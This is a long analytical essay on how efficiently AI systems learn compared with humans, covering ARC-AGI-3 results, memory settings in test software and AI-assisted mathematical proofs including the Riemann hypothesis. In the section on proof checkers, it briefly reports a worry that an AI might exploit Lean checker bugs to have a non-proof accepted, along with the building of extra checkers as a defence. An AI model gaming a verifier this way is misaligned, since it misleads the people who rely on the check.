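The deep Q-network needed about 38 days of continuous play to learn an Atari game, while the human tester it was compared with had about two hours of practice. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a program that also needed only two hours of play. It learned a model of each game and planned with that model, as AlphaZero plans with the rules of chess. EfficientZero matched or beat the human tester on at least half of the 26 games it was tested on. The 500-fold reduction in playing time came from better algorithms, not new data.

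The human tester also started with prior knowledge. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge in 2018 by redrawing a simple platform game. People finished the normal version, where ladders look like ladders and spikes look dangerous, in about two minutes. They needed over twenty when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't use what they already knew. A standard RL program took about as long on most of the altered versions as on the original. Much of the human advantage in such games evidently comes from prior knowledge.

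Very small networks have had similar success on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in Chollet's series, released in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from random weights for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It trained on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the puzzles it had to solve, and solved 44% of the public test set. CompressARC, which won a paper prize from ARC Prize, trains a new network on each puzzle with no other data and solves between 20% and 34%.

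That result suggests that neural networks don't always need huge amounts of data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only 7 million weights had become competitive without any pretraining. In the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 36% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These programs only solve grid puzzles, though, and nobody has built a broadly capable system this way. Vakde also points out that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles appears in the training puzzles.

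### Was evolution the human's pretraining?

A common reply to the 250,000-fold ratio is that evolution counts as pretraining, since a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error.

The genome is too small for evolution to count as pretraining in the LLM sense, since the part that selection preserves is at least 20,000 times smaller than the larger V4 model's weights. Evolution could not have stored an encyclopedia in it, and algebra and driving are too recent for evolution to have stored anything about them.

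Even a few megabytes of genetic information can specify a learner that is already good at the things its ancestors needed. A foal stands within an hour or two of birth, and newly hatched chicks prefer objects shaped like a hen. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome rather than from learning. He and his colleagues later built small networks that generated the starting weights of much larger ones, and some of the larger networks performed well with hardly any training.

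Evolution's contribution therefore looks more like designing the transformer than like pretraining a model. It produced a learning method, a set of rewards, and some helpful tendencies, such as attending to faces. Finding these took an enormous amount of experience, but anyone who copied them would not have to repeat the search. That supports Byrnes's view that the brain contains something worth finding, though a machine with the cortex's algorithm but none of the innate tendencies might need far more data than a child.

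### ARC-AGI-3 and learning as efficiency

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* put learning efficiency at the centre of the definition of intelligence. Its formula is long, but the core of it is a ratio:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks at which the system reaches a given level of skill. A chess program that needs a million games gets little credit for playing well. Someone who plays well after ten games gets a lot, unless they knew a very similar game already.

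ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea to 135 small games. Each game appears on a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, without being told that it is a maze or that the patrols matter. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

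The ARC Prize Foundation tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, gravity, inside and outside, and that some things move with a purpose. The designers also checked that random play would almost never win. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

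For the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game, and a successful attempt typically took eight minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people out of about ten finished it.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, which are the easier ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In two of the games, only two players got to the end.

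An AI system's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the system takes, and h is the median number among people *who completed the level*. If h is 10, a system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%. People don't score 100% either, since many get stuck. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

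### From under 1% to 100%

At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then started rising, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and its pages on later models. In the table, "Own notes" means the model carries forward only what it writes down in its reply. "Reasoning preserved" means the software also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

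| Model | Own notes | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The own-notes scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results list doesn't label the setting behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it is presumably the one with reasoning preserved.

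ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's play with the human baseline level by level. With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for the game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to track which coloured parts to move and in what order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze, added others for combat and the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw.

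### Why memory made such a difference

In July, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On each turn the model saw its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

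The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most the last 42 boards. The model kept what it had learned earlier only if it was in a note that had survived.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced a sixth as much text, mostly because it no longer had to start again on each move.

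Despite the name, preserved *reasoning* may not be the main reason for the higher scores. ARC Prize ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little or no private thinking to preserve. It still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's arrangement, compared with 35.2% when it had only its own notes. That suggests the summarised history accounts for much of the improvement. Oddly, with only its own notes, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't think in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the software keeps.

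In March, better memory was not enough for a model to succeed at every game. Using software from a Duke University team that let it search its history with code, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but stayed at 0% on another. Models have clearly improved since then. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a fair criticism of how the news was reported. Many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different conditions. Under the same conditions, they scored 62.7% and 7.8%.

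ARC Prize told The Decoder that using one standard setting for every developer makes comparisons between models fair, and it believes that a real AGI should be able to cope with that setting. For comparing models with people, though, the preserved setting seems better. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier thinking from one key press to the next. The extra memory also gives the model no information about the games.

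### What the scores refute, and what they leave open

The scores show that an LLM with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game from a human amount of experience. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected even a system that finished the games to need many more actions than a person. *ARC Prize 2025* had concluded that the reasoning of frontier models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". That conclusion now looks wrong, unless "knowledge" is broad enough to include what any child knows about objects.

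The result doesn't depend on one company's secret engineering, either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model from Alibaba. The system tests hypotheses with short runs of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs to files it can reread. Its weights are not trained on the test games. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard.

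Byrnes's linear algebra argument holds up better. The games are new, but their designers built them from ideas the models already have, and a typical successful person needs only eight minutes. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so players build some new understanding on old, but in far fewer layers than learning about eigenvectors requires.

Practice is a bigger worry, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within a game, which are one part of the denominator in Chollet's ratio. It leaves out what a model read in pretraining and any similar games it played during RL. The foundation believes that developers trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its first two benchmarks, whether or not they meant to. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, although nobody had mentioned the benchmark or the code.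 A developer could likewise generate thousands of small grid games to train on. Keeping the private games unlike the public ones makes this less effective, but a model that had practised on ten thousand such games would still have more experience than a person playing for the first time. Humans are therefore probably still ahead on Chollet's full definition.

ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score is not proof of AGI. Results from ordinary work support that caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

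### Learning to drive

Driving is the usual example of humans learning a physical skill quickly. A learner who practices for fifty hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 1,500 miles. Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, about 13,000 times as far as the learner, not counting more than ten billion miles in simulation. Later that year, it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

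By early 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Most of those miles were taxi rides by a system that could already drive, so this larger total, which people sometimes use for the comparison, doesn't measure how much experience the system needed to learn to drive.

Even the figure of 13,000 is not a like-for-like comparison. The teenager already knew what a pedestrian was and could guess that a child might run after a ball, while much of Waymo's data went into teaching its system to recognise such things. The two were also trained to different standards. American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers of 20 and over. Waymo wanted a system safer than an experienced adult, which takes more driving because any driver must cover many miles to encounter rare dangers. Its study of 56.7 million driverless miles reported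 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

Some of the gap would probably remain after allowing for all this, because a factor of 13,000 is so large. But the proper comparison would be with a current AI model that has broad knowledge of the world, and nobody has measured how much driving such a model would need to become as good as a new driver.

### Controlling an unfamiliar robot

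Byrnes goes further on physical skills, claiming that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. If so, the robot's hardware isn't what prevents it from doing useful work. Neither is a lack of data about that particular robot, since the operator starts with none.

He is right about simple jobs. People learn to fly a camera drone or pick things up with a remote-controlled arm in an afternoon. But "masters" would be too strong a word for harder work. Surgeons who switch to a robotic system commonly need dozens of operations before their operating times level off, even with years of training.

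Holding language models to the same standard would mean giving them and a group of people several hours to practice controlling a robot that neither had used before. A model that managed simple jobs on its first attempts would show some useful grasp of bodies and space. Its rate of improvement after that would show whether it adapts to a new body as fast as people do.

Robots can learn a single task from very little data when a person demonstrates it. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues gave a two-armed robot about ten minutes of demonstrations for each of several fiddly tasks, such as opening a small plastic cup and inserting a battery. Its success rate was mostly between 80% and 90%. The robot had to learn each task separately and in nearly the same surroundings, whereas a person who has put a battery into one remote control can do the same with another.

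### Money and energy per game

An efficient learner in Chollet's sense can still be expensive to run, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count the thinking between moves. The set on which ARC Prize tested Astra has 55 games, so the total bills convert to a cost per game:

| Player | Cost per game |
|---|---|
| Human tester, pay | $12.78, plus $5 for finishing |
| Human brain, priced as electricity | 0.07 cents |
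| GPT-6 Astra, own notes, maximum effort | $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved, high effort | $342 |
| Frieder's open system, electricity for the chip | about 2 cents |

Astra at its best costs about 27 times as much per attempt as a person is paid. But people often fail. If they finished 42% of the games, as they did in the public set, each finished game would cost about $35, and Astra would be roughly ten times as expensive. The private games are harder, so the real ratio is probably smaller.

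More reasoning sometimes lowered the cost. With its reasoning preserved, Astra cost $23,457 to run on the whole set with no reasoning effort and $17,332 with maximum effort.

The prices are a poor measure of energy use, because OpenAI's charges also cover chips, staff and profit. A rough estimate is possible for Frieder's system, which ran for nine hours on one Nvidia graphics card. The card draws up to 600 watts, so it used at most 5.4 kilowatt-hours. If those nine hours covered 55 games, each game took at most about 98 watt-hours. A brain draws about 20 watts, so over a 90-minute session of nine games it uses about 3.3 watt-hours per game, roughly a thirtieth as much.

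But a brain can't play without a body, and a resting adult uses about 100 watts. Counting the whole person raises the figure to 17 watt-hours per game and reduces the machine's disadvantage to a factor of six. Both estimates exclude the energy used to train the model and to raise the person. At these prices, the electricity for either player costs less than three cents a game, so energy is no reason to prefer a human player.

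## Can language models form new concepts?

The ARC-AGI-3 games used only ideas that the models already had. Many sceptics claim that LLMs use the concepts in their training data superbly, and even combine them in ways nobody has tried, but don't originate useful new ones. Byrnes holds a version of this view, and it fits his linear algebra argument, since a model that can't learn an unfamiliar subject from textbooks is unlikely to invent one. Mathematics is a good test of the claim because AI systems settled some of its most famous open questions in 2026.

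### What counts as a new concept

A result can be new without containing a new concept. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The method was new, but Strassen would have understood it at once because it required no new concepts. Connecting two previously unconnected subjects is more impressive, but it can also leave the concepts of both unchanged.

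Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, by contrast studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that preserve the relations between them. He treated the whole collection of rearrangements as an object in its own right, which he called a group. Groups explain why equations of the fifth degree have no general formula. Chemists now use them to classify crystals and physicists use them to classify particles, which are problems Galois never considered.

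In a 2025 debate about whether AGI is near, one sceptic proposed judging LLMs by whether mathematicians adopt their concepts. AlphaEvolve's discoveries hadn't impressed the sceptic, who thought a program could make them by working through the possibilities in a field with a lot of algebraic structure. Producing mathematical concepts would be fairly strong evidence of general intelligence. When a reader later asked about LLMs that had solved open problems, the sceptic answered that it would be surprising, even alarming, if mathematicians started taking lots of concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and using them in further theory. The sceptic also allowed that some interesting concepts might be easy to find, in which case passing the test would mean less. This caveat leaves a lot of room to dismiss a positive result, but the test has the advantage of not requiring an exact definition of a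 concept, because it depends on what mathematicians do.

In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a chess-playing neural network, for patterns that influenced its play but were missing from top-level human games. They then picked positions that illustrated these patterns. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. So people can learn concepts from a neural network. But AlphaZero is not an LLM and never imitated human games, which is the difference Byrnes cares about.

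### From First Proof to the Riemann hypothesis

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already found the answers and kept them encrypted for about a week, so no model could have read them. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six, according to most of the experts who assessed its answers, and OpenAI's solved about five. The organisers noted that they were testing only the last stage of research, since a person had already asked each question and chosen the concepts used to state it.

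Much bigger results followed. In May OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

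Also in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) accepted the proof but said it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it builds on.

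November brought the Riemann hypothesis and then two proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture from 1979 that VP and VNP are different. Valiant's conjecture concerns two similar-looking sums. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each sum has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut, built from additions and multiplications, exists for the permanent. (The better-known P versus NP question remained open.)

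None of these results alone shows whether AI can form concepts. The unit distance and Riemann results are the most useful to examine, because mathematicians have written a good deal about where the ideas behind them came from.

### Number theory for a geometry problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He had a good construction, a square grid shrunk so that many pairs are one unit apart. On an ordinary grid, the number of points at distance √m from a given point is the number of ways to write m as a² + b², counting signs and order. There are 8 ways for m = 5, 16 for 5 × 13 = 65, and 32 for 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105. Multiplying m by a new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the count.

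But the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow much faster than the count, and the advantage increases more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, and most specialists believed him.

Points on the grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi with whole-number parts. OpenAI's model replaced these with number systems of higher and higher dimension, in which the same few primes split into more and more factors. This rapidly increases the supply of numbers of length one, and the construction then maps everything back to the plane. It works only if the number systems do not become too complex as the dimension grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite sequences of such systems, called class field towers. In the resulting sets of n points, the number of unit distances grows like n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ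 above zero, which Erdős thought impossible.

People chose the problem but didn't guide the model to the argument. Every major ingredient was decades old, and mathematicians had used class field towers in the 1980s to pack spheres densely in high dimensions. Arul Shankar, one of the number theorists who examined the proof, still credited the model with an original and ingenious idea. Byrnes answers that mathematicians with the right background can quickly follow the solution using concepts they already have. His answer is compatible with Shankar's praise, because the model made a connection that geometers had missed for 80 years but added no concept to either field.

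### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average, even though nobody can predict the next prime from the earlier ones. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is one million.

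Bernhard Riemann traced these errors to the zeros of what is now called the zeta function. Each relevant zero, with real part β, adds a wave of height roughly x^β to the error. The hypothesis is that β is always ½. If some zero had β = 0.6, its wave at x = 10²⁰ would be about 10¹² high, a hundred times what the hypothesis allows. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that earlier in 2026 an AI had proved that β is never more than 3/8 away from ½.

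Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a more general version. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. For any small ε, a measure of the error in the primes stays below x^(½+9ε) throughout certain very long ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
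2. A zero with β above ½ would eventually break that limit. With β = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, for example, the wave grows like x^0.6 but the limit only like x^0.59. So no such zero exists.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about β = ½, so there are no zeros on the other side either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler, related problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation has, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated several times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions rather than 1,000.

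Mathematicians recognise repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, a standard way of carrying highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. Each lift stands in for one more repeat of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. When X is a trillion, that is a million lifts in a row, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

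Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he steered the early work. He chose the comparison with Stepanov and had Claude combine two ideas that already worked together in a toy version, one of which he considers new. The proof came about six weeks later. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he knows little about some of the theory used in the final argument. People developed that theory, which includes Galois representations and Iwasawa-style bounds, over decades.

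### Did the Riemann proof need a new concept?

In March Terence Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need either a new kind of mathematics or an undiscovered link between existing fields. In October, five weeks before the proof, he still thought the hypothesis was out of reach for current AI and guessed that people and AI might make further progress around 2050.

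The solution is uncomfortable for the sceptics whether or not it required a new concept. If Alpöge and Claude only had to recombine existing concepts, new ones matter less for the hardest problems than leading mathematicians believed. If they needed a new concept, an LLM helped create it, though it's hard to say how much Claude contributed because Alpöge is a gifted number theorist.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador argues that the proof recombines existing ideas. He sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far seen no new kind of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess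 in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could.

But his map can't settle the question. It assigns every step to an existing field, mostly based on file names, so a new concept would end up in the nearest old field. Zador also says that he is not a mathematician. The comparison with Deep Blue is doubtful too, because Alpöge describes weeks of trying and discarding analogies, which resembles ordinary research more than an exhaustive search.

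Most specialists say it is too early to tell. Williams attributes this to the proof's length, breadth and rough state. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, but no readable paper. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that this isn't a proof because a proof has to give people insight. That dispute is about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true either way. But they identify a real difficulty for the adoption test, because mathematicians can't adopt a concept until they have extracted it from the code.

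### What a proof checker adds

Sceptics also object that AI mathematicians have a source of certainty that human mathematicians never needed. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, but Newton and Leibniz developed calculus about 150 years before anyone gave it rigorous foundations. The sceptics argue that a system that needs a reliable check on each attempt may be no use in fields where nobody can provide one.

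A checker makes very long arguments possible. Without one, if each of 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance of no mistakes would be about 1 in 24 million. People also need a checker to trust the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, after several independent programs had accepted it and two other programs had confirmed that it proves the right statement. That statement came from Mathlib, a shared mathematics library that people had built and vetted.

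Even proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), who develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding these bugs in 2026, which led some people to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a proof. He had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He and others responded by building more checkers, including one with a proof of its own correctness.

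But a checker only accepts or rejects. It didn't produce Stepanov's argument or the chain of theta lifts. OpenAI's model didn't need a checker to present the unit distance disproof, which it wrote in ordinary mathematical prose for people to check. Human mathematicians have had sources of certainty too. Newton, for example, could compare results from his calculus with the orbits of the planets.

The objection is stronger when it concerns training. Reinforcement learning works best with a dependable reward, which mathematics provides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Whether they can also train AI to form new concepts therefore depends largely on whether anyone can test a concept.

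Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, doubts that machines can currently form new concepts. Collas, a mathematician, regards deciding which definitions are worth making as the constructive half of mathematics, and wrote in August that no system yet did this. A program can learn to rank definitions by an existing measure of quality, but a definition's value depends on what people later build on it, which nobody knows when it is made. Collas also says that nothing known prevents a system from proposing its own definitions, and wouldn't bet against larger models doing so.

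Compression is a partial measure of whether a system has formed a new concept. DreamCoder kept a new function if it made a collection of solutions shorter, and proofs could be treated similarly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Much of the reduction may come from removing repetition, so it isn't evidence of a new concept. But it shows that AI can help compress a huge argument, and people often find the concepts in an argument by compressing it.

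### Waiting for mathematicians to decide

Defenders of LLMs reply that people take time to recognise an important concept. Galois's main work appeared in print only in 1846, 14 years after his death, and groups took decades more to become a standard tool. By that timetable, a concept formed by an LLM in 2026 might look like a technical trick until the 2040s.

Mathematicians adopt some concepts faster. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2011, and others were using them within a few years. The Riemann proof is also getting far more attention from mathematicians than Galois got. If the proof contains a concept of similar value, mathematicians should start using that concept fairly soon.

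On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single statement about averages over primes, and reworked the part of the argument that uses repeated theta lifts. It didn't derive the hard arithmetic bound. A mathematician had thus taken an idea from an AI-assisted proof and developed it within two weeks. This is a faint sign that the 2025 test could be met, but the test requires people to use such ideas elsewhere, and Holtz used this one to understand the same theorem.

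The defenders' other reply is that most human research is recombination too. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million scientific papers and found that the most influential papers mostly drew on familiar combinations of earlier work, with a few unusual combinations mixed in. Few mathematicians introduce a concept that others adopt, but nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts a colleague's remark that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts, and hardly any human would meet that standard either.

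This reply works against the claim that a single LLM falls short of a single typical scientist, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, who compares *groups* of people with groups of AI systems. A few people in each generation introduce new concepts, and everyone else benefits. Collas cites a 2026 comparison in which LLMs' research ideas tended to connect existing topics and covered a narrower range than human papers did. If thousands of copies of a model all shared that tendency, running more of them wouldn't help. The sceptic's test also dates from before the Riemann proof, so at least one sceptic set the standard in advance.

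### Byrnes's Riemann example

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that could stay unsolved for a very long time, regardless of the prize. Alpöge and Claude proved it 17 months later. This doesn't refute his underlying argument, because nobody found a proof for 167 years even though one existed, and Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm has gone undiscovered in the same way for a shorter time. But the proof also doesn't support his guess that the missing algorithm is simple, since even the compact version of the proof is 76,000 lines long.

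The proof does make past failure weaker evidence of future failure, since LLMs gave mathematicians a kind of help they had never had before. The same help might speed up the search for a learning algorithm. But Riemann had stated his hypothesis exactly, and Lean could confirm a solution in a day. Researchers can test how well a candidate learning algorithm learns, but nobody can yet write down what the right one has to do.

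Byrnes does not appear to have responded publicly to the Riemann proof. By the standard he applied to the unit distance result, it is a harder case for him, because mathematicians can't yet follow it with the concepts they have, though that may only be because of its length. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has been writing a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hardest part to thirteen statements that he had yet to prove outright. Byrnes can treat the proof as another case of recombination if those statements turn out to follow from familiar theory, but not if mathematicians need a new definition to understand the argument and then start using it on other problems.

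## What each view implies for timing, takeoff and safety

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if LLMs never reach it, contrary to what some LLM skeptics conclude. If AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer, he argued, there is a 25% chance that it will come within about three years. If AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning, he put the same 25% chance on about five years.

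### How long a paradigm lasts

Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted n years will last about n more. He gave only his results, but a simple formula reproduces them. Assume that today is a random moment in the life of the current paradigm. There is then a 25% chance that the paradigm is in the last quarter of its life, in which case the time left is at most a third of the time gone. In general, the chance of a successor within t years is

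P = t / (n + t)

and P reaches 25% at t = n/3. Alexander dates transformers from 2017, modern deep learning from 2010 and neural networks from the 1950s, which gives these waiting times in years:

| Successor to | Age in 2026 | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 | 16 | 48 |
| Neural networks | about 70 | 23 | 70 | 210 |

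The assumption of a random moment is doubtful. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between 1967, when networks with several layers appeared, and deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1970 would have given a 93% chance of a successor by 2010, but it took the whole 40 years to arrive. The transformer came seven years after deep learning. Two such different intervals can't confirm any rule, and the answer depends heavily on which row of the table one uses.

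Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests because the number of AI researchers is growing fast. But he also writes that the leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, so most of the new researchers may be working on LLMs. The formula also estimates the time to the next advance of a certain size, which may not be the one required for AGI. A successor to the transformer could make training ten times cheaper and still lack whatever Byrnes thinks LLMs lack.

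Byrnes's own forecast, from June 2025, is "probably 5–25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050. He expects a much bigger change than the switch to transformers, so deep learning is the fairer comparison. In 2025 the formula would have given a 25% chance of a successor to deep learning within five years, 37.5% in the twenty years after that, and 37.5% later still. Byrnes therefore puts a higher probability on his range than the formula would. He doubts anyone will get there in under five years, judging from where researchers are now. Against longer estimates, he points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that those years included building huge data centres and training a new workforce, which he thinks the next paradigm won't require.

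Other forecasts overlap with his. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Patel that his timeline was around ten years, though he didn't rule out LLMs getting there sooner. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the main route. None of these numbers comes from a tested method. Nobody in this group treats the need for a new paradigm as a reason to stop worrying, and Byrnes notes that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change and infrastructure.

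### Could language models find the successor?

Many people who expect LLMs to automate AI research think that LLMs would also discover any paradigm that replaces them, which would make the new paradigm one more step in a process already under way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that LLMs will only be useful tools in the search. He adds that even if he is wrong about that, he isn't sure he cares, because he considers the world before the new paradigm a lesser problem that most safety researchers are already working on, and he wants to prepare for what comes after.

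The first reply is weaker if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system needs very little computation, because thousands of LLM agents could then test variations in parallel. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If the search for a new algorithm sped up as much, a wait of 5 to 25 years would become 2½ to 12½ years.

But progress is harder to measure in this search than in LLM research. If an unfinished brain-like algorithm does nothing better than an LLM, as Byrnes expects, an agent would struggle to tell a promising candidate from a useless one.

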